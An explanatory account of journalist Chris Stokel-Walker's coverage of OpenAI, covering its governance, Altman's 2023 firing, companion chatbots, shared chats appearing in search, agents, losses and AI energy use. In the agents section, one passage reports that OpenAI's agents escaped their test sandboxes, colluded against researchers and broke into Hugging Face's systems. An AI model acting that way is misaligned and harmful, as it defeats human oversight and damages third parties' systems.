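# Chris Stokel-Walker's reporting on OpenAI and the generative AI industry

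## The journalist, his outlets and the company he covers most

Chris Stokel-Walker is a British freelance journalist who writes about technology. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he has reported on the company and its rivals for newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. These companies make generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

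According to his Newcastle University staff profile, *Chris Stokel-Walker*, he lectures at the university, helps run a local news project with student volunteers, and writes for outlets including the New York Times, the BBC, the Economist and New Scientist. He covered online video and social media before AI, and his first books were *YouTubers* (2019) and *TikTok Boom* (2021). In 2023 he published a short history of the internet and presented *Artificial Implosion*, a documentary for BBC Radio 4. Author pages at Tom's Hardware and Inverse, both titled *Chris Stokel-Walker*, also list a doctorate in journalism, frequent appearances on the BBC and CNN, and work for Fast Company.

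*How AI Ate the World*, a beginner's history of the field, was published in May 2024. According to Simon & Schuster's catalogue entry, *How AI Ate the World* (2024), one of the book's questions is whether the existential threat that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warn about is realistic or "a smokescreen" for their own growing power. Tech Observer's *How AI Ate The World Review* described the book as sceptical but not alarmist, and highlighted its warning against repeating the regulatory mistake that societies made with social media.

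As a freelance, Stokel-Walker sells each article separately and writes to the length, audience and house style of the outlet buying it. Editors usually write the headline, and they may cut or reorder the text. Two of his articles on the same OpenAI product can therefore differ in tone because he wrote one for a business magazine and the other for a science magazine, rather than because he changed his mind.

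The form of a piece is a better guide to his opinions than the name of the publication. In a news report, he describes what happened and attributes anything contestable to somebody else. His own view can show only in which facts he puts first and whom he asks for comment, and this is weak evidence because deadlines and the editor's brief shape both. A feature gives him more room to frame the question and link the interviews, and he may end with his own judgement. In a column, a broadcast interview or a social media post, he speaks for himself.

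Stokel-Walker sometimes combines reporting and opinion. In November 2025 he posted on the social network Bluesky that Australia's national security chief was using Copilot, an AI assistant, to write speeches (Stokel-Walker, 2025). This came from a freedom of information request in Australia that followed up one of his own in Britain. He added, "God help us." Most newspapers would print the news but would probably cut the comment.

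The quotations in Stokel-Walker's news reports need the most care, because a reader who infers his view of OpenAI from them will mostly get the views of the people he interviews. If he quotes a computer scientist who calls a product overhyped, he thought the opinion worth printing, but he does not necessarily share it.

This account draws on his articles for the Independent and other general and specialist titles. It covers only part of his output because it leaves out the articles he writes for the Guardian and Wired.

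### OpenAI from non-profit to capped-profit company

Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In its founding statement OpenAI (2015) promised to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs. They and other backers, including the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The founders also said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

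OpenAI later stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. Because the term is loose, directors whose whole legal purpose is to make AGI turn out well have a great deal of freedom to decide what serves that purpose.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said he had a conflict of interest because he was recruiting AI specialists for his car company, Tesla. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, recount this and the lawsuits that followed: Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement, dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August. The second suit reached trial in 2026.

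By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company. The non-profit would control it. Investors and employees could each earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance, and anything above it belonged to the non-profit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

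Few investments in young companies return a hundredfold, so the cap would hardly matter for an ordinary business. But the founders expected that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than they owed to investors and staff, and they wanted the surplus to go to the public. At the time, the subsidiary employed about 100 people, and OpenAI planned to concentrate "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

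Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed up to $13 billion. It held 49% of the operating company, according to Fried and Reiter. As The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* points out, Microsoft had no seat on the non-profit's board, and so no vote on how the directors ran the business. The non-profit had control, though its own share of the equity was only about 2%, according to 2023 press reports that critics of the company cite in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

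ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser type a question and get a fluent answer. It turned OpenAI from a laboratory that had planned to put off commercial products into the operator of one of the most popular services on the internet. The older worries remained, and in July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI smarter than people under control. Concern about that problem is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and part of the movement gives priority to AI risk. Press coverage of the period also often uses "doomer", a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy or disempower humanity. The label obscures disagreements among such people about how likely the danger is and what to do about it.

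### How a non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive

Under the 2019 arrangement, the mission legally took priority over the investors. Their paperwork opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that they might lose everything and would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". All of them signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The directors also chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors appear to have had no obligation except to carry out the mission, and find no legal duty that would have stopped them from harming investors.

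In a hypothetical example, six trustees run a charity whose purpose is clean drinking water. They set up a company to make water filters, and it does so well that outsiders pay billions of dollars for half of the shares. The shares entitle these investors to some of the profit but give them no vote on who runs the company. Only the trustees can appoint its manager, and the charity's rules require them to consider only clean water. If four of the six decide they can no longer rely on what the manager tells them about the filters, they have a majority and can legally dismiss the manager the same day without asking the investors, however much the company is worth.

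OpenAI's board in November 2023 was set up the same way, with three executives and three outsiders in charge of a company worth tens of billions of dollars. That month the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. The trustees cannot make the engineers stay or oblige anyone to keep lending money and computers, a practical limit on their power that is not in the charity's rules.

Lawyers disagree about how such a board is likely to fail. The usual criticism is that it will be too weak, because a company that constantly needs capital will end up doing what investors want. Fried and Reiter also see a danger that directors who answer to nobody will do too much and damage both the investors and the mission. Their precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could overrule the parent company, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors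 moved to end sales in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and its settlement let the Israeli licensee sell the ice cream there permanently. The comparison is instructive but rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, that have taken investors' money without giving the investors a way to remove such directors.

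### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It argued in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors providing capital on the scale it now needed required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". According to The Fletcher School, a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities in their states, and they insisted that the non-profit keep control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised version on 28 October.

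The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings when the restructuring was completed as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The profit cap is gone, and the Foundation instead has ordinary shares and a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI valued the 26% at about $130 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the combined value of the shares and share rights at the end of 2025 as about $167 billion.

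The Foundation now controls the company mainly through its sole power to appoint directors, whom it can replace at any time. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. On safety and security matters, the company's charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups.

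In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain called it a significant downgrade from the old one, while Fried and Reiter think that little has changed. The last two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because Fried and Reiter ask whether investors can restrain the directors, while the campaigners ask whether the directors must put the mission first. Under either structure, investors mostly cannot restrain them. Until 2025 the directors had to put the mission first across the whole business. Now they must do so only on safety and security; elsewhere they may strike the balance as they see fit, and they could still lawfully dismiss a chief executive.

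Almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 Foundation directors, only two of whom serve on the Foundation's board alone: Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine owe one duty to a charity and another to a company with shareholders, and have to keep track of which applies. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. OpenAI is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the campaigners have asked it to confirm that the Foundation will still appoint the directors afterwards.

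## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman as chief executive. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back and to replace most of its own members. Stokel-Walker's *Doomers vs tech boomers* (2023), a long feature for the Independent, came out on Wednesday evening. None of the four directors had yet explained the decision in any detail, so he had to guess their reasons. Three of them have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, so it is now possible to check his guesses.

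### Five days and three chief executives

The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-answering website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to a reconstruction in The Japan Times that December, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel at about noon, expecting to meet Sutskever, and found all four there. OpenAI (2023) then announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work.

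Stokel-Walker quotes the words "not consistently candid" but says they referred to Altman's "business dealings". This wrongly suggests that Altman had misled an investor or a customer, when the directors were complaining that he had misled the board.

The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and two days later gave the job to Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft offered him and Altman jobs and a budget for an AI laboratory of their own. OpenAI's staff refused to attend a meeting to welcome Shear, and many responded to the announcement of his appointment with middle-finger emojis.

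According to Stokel-Walker, 96 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories claimed that Microsoft had jobs for anyone who left. Other reports from the time gave similar figures. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter published that Monday, put the share at more than 95 per cent, and Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) counted over 700 signatures at a company of 700-odd people.

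Under Tuesday's agreement, D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Soon afterwards, Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

Stokel-Walker gets this sequence broadly right but leaves out several of the people who mattered. His article doesn't mention Toner and McCauley, two of the four board members who fired Altman, and Murati appears only as an unnamed "CTO" in a quotation from someone else. He also omits Sutskever's change of sides. Goudarzi (2023) reported in *A tale of two camps* that on the Monday Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and joined the employees threatening to leave. Two days later,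 Stokel-Walker still presented him as the leader of the cautious side.

### The split between Altman and Sutskever

In Stokel-Walker's account, the firing came from a disagreement between Altman and Sutskever about how fast to develop AI. Altman was a "smooth operator" who had spent his career raising money. Sutskever was an academic researcher who had grown more worried about the technology and was leading the Superalignment team. Stokel-Walker suggests that Sutskever decided Altman was neglecting safety, and that this prompted the board to fire him.

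Stokel-Walker thinks Altman shared some of the doomers' worries until commercial success calmed them. Altman had told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. On this reading, the two men began with similar fears and came to disagree as OpenAI grew. Microsoft's money added to the strain. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told Stokel-Walker that the partnership had encouraged OpenAI to tailor its models to Microsoft and raise its valuation, which fit poorly with the non-profit's goals.

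Stokel-Walker hedges almost every sentence about causes. Slowing development "appears" to have been the goal, the quarrel with Sutskever is "widely" believed, and it "seems possible" that Sutskever acted over safety. These hedges accurately reflect what he did not know. But he offers no competing explanation, and the article's headline, probably written by an editor, has no hedge.

Others read events the same way that week. Goudarzi cites reports in the Atlantic and the New York Times of a struggle between enthusiasts for rapid commercial growth and people who feared for humanity. Platformer had published evidence against this reading two days before Stokel-Walker's article. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear had written that the board did not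 remove Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Lightcap needed to reassure staff, but Shear owed his job to the directors and had less reason to protect Altman. Sutskever's remark to staff that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity" supported the safety explanation. Stokel-Walker's article included none of this evidence, though he could have weighed it and still preferred his explanation.

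Stokel-Walker is firmer about the fear of AGI itself, calling the idea that it might turn on its makers "a niche belief" strongly held by people around effective altruism. His harshest quotation comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, author of *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, who says that doomers funded by effective altruism have become "destroyers of a leading AI company". Nobody in the article defends the board in reply.

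Stokel-Walker's description of the belief as "niche" is hard to reconcile with the people he writes about. By his own account, Altman and Sutskever, who were running the leading company in the field, both held versions of it. Geoffrey Hinton, whom he introduces as Sutskever's teacher and a "godfather of AI", had left Google to warn about the danger, as the Columbia Journalism Review recalled a week later. Other leading researchers, among them Yann LeCun of Meta, thought such warnings exaggerated, but the belief was not marginal among AI's leading figures.

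### The case for candour and conduct

Later evidence mostly suggests instead that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them. Reports supporting this explanation began to appear within weeks. In December 2023 the New Yorker reported that Altman had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, and that some felt he had misrepresented other directors' views. A person familiar with Altman's side admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied any manipulation. The Washington Post reported that senior employees had complained to the board about how he treated staff.

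Sutskever is the most important witness because Stokel-Walker's explanation depends on his motives. Lawyers in Musk's case questioned him on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a 52-page memo that he had written for the outside directors at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination." He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

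Other parts of the testimony are hard to reconcile with the idea that he acted mainly out of caution. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He said the other directors were much more open to the merger than he was, and that he "really did not want" it.

Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. In recorded testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, she said her complaint about Altman was "not about safety" but about the chaos he created by telling different people different things (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider). Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

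Toner gave several examples in a May 2024 podcast interview, which the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes at length. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had lied to other directors to push her out after she published a paper he disliked. She said he could explain away any single incident, but that after years of such incidents all four directors had stopped believing him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in her trial testimony she again described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause".

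The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the affair, reached a similar view after interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It ruled out concerns about product safety and the pace of development as causes, which were the two parts of Stokel-Walker's explanation. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

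None of this evidence is perfect. The review's clients were Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. It repeated a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Sutskever never checked with the executive who had told Murati. Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, has denied that the firm fired Altman. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had not changed his view of Altman.

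The ChatGPT example is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI released the chatbot as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months, and its staff did not expect it to become so popular. Stokel-Walker himself reports that the highest guess in an office bet was 100,000 users. However, Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, also testified that the whole board had objected to the lack of notice. She now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

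Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted "the misunderstandings". But the accusations come from people with different interests. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain from accusing its chief executive of lying.

### The case for safety and speed

Toner's podcast interview gives some support to Stokel-Walker's reading. She said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well these were working. Her complaint was about both honesty and safety, which the directors could hardly separate given their mission.

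Sutskever made the same connection in one item of his memo, where he accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This would be strong evidence if Molo had established it, but Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

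McCauley's testimony explains why the outside directors cared so much. She said they doubted that the non-profit was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her reply put the mission far above the business, which few directors of an ordinary company would do.

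Taylor and Summers rejected the idea that safety concerns explained the firing. Toner and McCauley (2024) had criticised the company in the Economist, in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*. Taylor and Summers replied by citing WilmerHale's findings and added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". But Toner's complaint was that Altman had misled the old board, and his openness with the new one does not settle whether he did. Taylor also responded to Toner's podcast interview, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* that this response contradicted almost nothing she had said.

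The evidence best supports the view that the board fired Altman because it could not trust him, and that this mattered more to it than it would to most boards because of what it was supposed to protect. Concern about safety may also have been a motive, especially for Toner and McCauley. A wish to slow the company down is very unlikely to have been one, and no director has testified that it was. Stokel-Walker was right that Sutskever was central and that the non-profit's mission was in tension with a fast-growing business, but he was probably wrong about why Sutskever and Altman had fallen out.

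Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee, had said that Altman was nice to him but "deceptive" and "manipulative", and had lied to him several times. In the article, Stokel-Walker uses this to qualify his description of the loyalty Altman inspired. He does not connect it with the board's complaint about Altman's candour, although the two accusations are nearly the same.

His point about Microsoft is also better supported for Altman's return than for the firing. There is little evidence that the partnership led the directors to fire Altman. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to take in Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted a statement that Nadella was instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing a new board.

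### Dates and other details

Near the end of the article, Stokel-Walker quotes Altman's blog post "How To Be Successful", in which Altman called it "a big secret" that people can bend the world to their will surprisingly often. He dates the post to January 2013, but Upcarta's *How To Be Successful* (2019), a catalogue entry for the post, gives the date as 24 January 2019, and If I Was Starting Today's *Revisiting How To Be Successful By Sam Altman* also places it in 2019. The correct date would have served Stokel-Walker better, because in January 2019 Altman was about to become OpenAI's full-time chief executive, whereas in 2013 he was not yet president of Y Combinator and OpenAI did not exist. Stokel-Walker's verb, "boasted", is also a little unfair. In the post, the line introduces advice about persistence, and a few sentences later Altman warns readers that they usually won't get what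 they ask for.

Other details are also imprecise. The crisis lasts seven days in the introduction and five in the article. Stokel-Walker calls OpenAI "profitable", though Platformer had reported that ChatGPT was nowhere near making a profit. He writes that Musk stopped funding the laboratory because Altman was putting speed ahead of people, which is close to Musk's version. Altman told the jury that Musk left after the other founders refused to give him control. Stokel-Walker's word for the firing, "takeover", favours one side, since the directors were using a power they already had. McCauley testified to hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

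### Did the failure make Altman harder to restrain?

At the end of the article, Andrew Hundt, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Stokel-Walker that the turmoil showed how much AI governance depends on personal power, and he calls for government oversight that the industry has not captured. Stokel-Walker concludes that one attempt to rein in Altman over risks, "whether real or not", has failed, so the bar for trying again "just got a lot higher".

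He does not explain why, but the reason can be inferred from the events he describes. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they lost because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Any later board would know this could happen again and would want a much stronger case before acting. Platformer had made a similar prediction about the whole industry two days earlier.

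If the board fired Altman for a lack of candour, it was not trying to restrain him over the risks of AI, and Stokel-Walker misdescribes what failed. His conclusion still holds, and may even be stronger. Dishonesty towards the board is one of the most ordinary reasons for dismissing a chief executive. If directors could not keep Altman out for that reason, they would find it even harder to remove a popular leader over a danger that many of the staff might not believe in.

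In a 2024 podcast clip that Molo played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the directors expressed full confidence in him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of that year, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. By the time she left, the company had decided to disband both her team and the Superalignment team. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues more generally that companies like OpenAI will keep drifting towards profit, because limiting shareholders' power does not limit that of other stakeholders.

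Musk's lawsuit was another failed attempt to remove Altman, but it is poor evidence for the argument. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury took two hours in May 2026 to reject the claims because Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether he was right. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

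The main objection to Stokel-Walker's argument is that the 2023 board made avoidable mistakes. WilmerHale found that it had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had tested its evidence, won over the senior executives and explained itself on the first day might have kept enough staff to survive. Murati shared many of the complaints about Altman but still wanted him back because she thought the company was about to fall apart. The failure may therefore have taught later directors to prepare better as well as to be afraid.

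Nobody has tested that, and the lack of a second attempt proves little, since the present directors say they are satisfied with Altman. A board can also restrain a chief executive without dismissing him. For example, the Safety and Security Committee twice requested a delay without threatening Altman's job or giving the staff a reason to revolt.

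## Products, competition, money and energy

Since the board crisis, Stokel-Walker has written about practical uses of AI as well as its dangers. On 28 November 2023, a week after Altman's return, Fortune published his feature "AI can be a game changer for neurodivergent employees". In June 2025 the magazine ran his articles on two businesses that use AI. One is AMP, which is trying to make recycling profitable, and the other is a start-up that helps farmers cut losses and keep their cows healthy. These subjects suggest that he is not an opponent of the technology.

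### Chatbot companions

Stokel-Walker's Fortune feature of 12 February 2025 was headlined "Can AI make us lose our minds?", followed by a warning that chatbot companions "can prey on our vulnerabilities in unsettling ways". These chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or confidant.

There is good evidence that people become attached to these products. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes Mike, who had created a companion named Anne with the app Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he told the researcher Jaime Banks that he felt he was losing the love of his life and hoped Anne could come back. Some scientists worry that users will become dependent on companions in the long term. Mike's case also shows that a supplier can end the relationship by shutting down the product.

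What experts told Time supports the warning about vulnerabilities more than the idea that AI makes people lose their minds. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, said that "AI psychosis" may be a misnomer because the cases mostly involve delusions, without the other symptoms of psychosis. Psychiatrists said they saw familiar vulnerabilities in a new setting rather than a new disorder.

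It does not clear the companies, because a rare effect can still harm many people. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If a chatbot with that many users worsened the delusions of one in 100,000, it would harm 4,000 people. The true rate could be much higher or lower.

OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT for Teens. In *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, Tangermann (2026) thought it unlikely to improve matters much, but he relied on early impressions, which cannot show how the product affects teenagers over months of use.

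### Private conversations in Google's results

In the summer of 2025 Fast Company, another magazine Stokel-Walker writes for, found that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Fast Company Middle East's version, *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?*, has no byline, so it is evidence of the magazine's coverage of OpenAI and not of his own views.

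The reporter searched Google for part of the web address that ChatGPT creates when a user clicks "Share", and found nearly 4,500 conversations. Some described addiction, abuse or mental illness in enough detail to identify the person. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, said the discovery further confirmed that OpenAI "is not trustworthy". Rachel Tobac, a security analyst, said many users did not realize that tools like ChatGPT could expose their private questions.

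OpenAI and Google declined to comment, but the article itself contains the best defence of OpenAI. Shared conversations appeared in searches only if users chose to make them discoverable, and OpenAI warned users not to share sensitive information. The opening paragraphs leave out the need to opt in and give the impression that clicking "Share" was enough. The problem was therefore a badly designed option that people misunderstood, not a leak of private files.

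OpenAI soon removed the feature, calling it a "short-lived experiment", as Morris (2025) reported in Fortune. Stokel-Walker had warned that 4,500 was probably an undercount, and 404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets* later put the number at nearly 100,000. His main finding has held up well. Véliz's wider judgement is harder to test because OpenAI released a risky feature but also withdrew it quickly.

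### Agents and the supposed ceiling

Two of Stokel-Walker's articles for BBC Science Focus are about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The magazine introduced one by asking whether generative AI's abilities could be "hitting a ceiling already", and promised in the headline that the next systems would "think and act for us". It introduced the other by asking how far agents would go and what risks they would bring.

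OpenAI released its web-browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025 as a research preview, available only to customers paying $200 a month. In September 2026 it introduced dots, cartoon-like assistants meant to work around the clock. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, three weeks earlier, according to *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* (Wright, 2026).

Generative AI models have kept improving quickly instead of hitting a ceiling, and the agents that were supposed to come next run on the same kind of model as the chatbots. But this progress came from later systems, so it does not show that the chatbots of the time were better than their critics thought.

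Wright reports that OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environments where researchers were testing them, worked together against the researchers' wishes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents need access to other systems to be useful, and that access lets them do damage that a chatbot confined to conversation cannot.

### Rivals and losses

OpenAI, which Stokel-Walker wrongly called profitable in 2023, has since lost increasing amounts of money. It expected to lose nearly $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Sharon Goldman (2025) in *What OpenAI’s growing focus on product design tells us about AI’s future*. In 2025 it took in more than $13 billion and reported a net loss of $38.53 billion, though Clark (2026) notes in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics* that accounting charges from the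 company's restructuring inflated the loss.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. The yearly and quarterly losses are not directly comparable because they use different accounting measures.

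OpenAI says its losses are an investment. It planned to keep losing money through 2028 and become highly profitable by 2030, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. An estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives this some support. For every $100 OpenAI earned from GPT-5 and the models sold alongside it, about $70 went on the computing needed to answer users. Other running costs, such as staff and marketing, came to about $35, leaving a loss of about $5, which is close to breaking even given the uncertainty. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which raised the loss to roughly $25, although Microsoft paid some revenue back. These figures exclude research and development.

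OpenAI could plausibly make money by selling an existing model, but it must also pay to develop the next one. Its plan works only if each model earns enough before a rival matches it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that Goldman described as largely as good as OpenAI's at a fraction of the price. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman that OpenAI was still trying to win business customers with better models while its lead was shrinking. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could offer those customers whole platforms for running AI and connecting it to the customers' own data.

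Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, was more optimistic. He compared ChatGPT's name to Kleenex and thought OpenAI needed only a small lead to keep its users, but could never be "5% or 10% behind". By December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest public models, and the best freely downloadable ones were Chinese and some months behind. OpenAI had stayed near the front, as Levie said it must, but its lead wasn't large enough to protect its prices.

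OpenAI's sales may also have stalled. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so $50 billion means about $4.2 billion a month. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and two flat months are too few to prove otherwise. According to Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, somebody had adjusted a widely reported September figure of $70 billion upward to count sales through partners in full. The difference between that figure and November's therefore does not mean that sales collapsed.

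The losses also complicate Stokel-Walker's 2023 suggestion that commercial success had calmed Altman's fears, because a company that loses money as it grows has a different reason to move fast. It must keep persuading investors to pay for the next model.

### The energy forecast

In November 2025 New Scientist published Stokel-Walker's report "AI power use forecast finds the industry far off track to net zero". A company reaches net zero when it removes or offsets as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. According to a summary of the New Scientist coverage by the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, the industry would probably miss its 2030 goals without coordinated action on efficiency, renewable energy and open reporting.

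Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) made the forecast in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*. One of them, the Cornell engineer Fengqi You, began modelling data centres' footprint three years earlier, when the AI boom was just starting, according to Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*.

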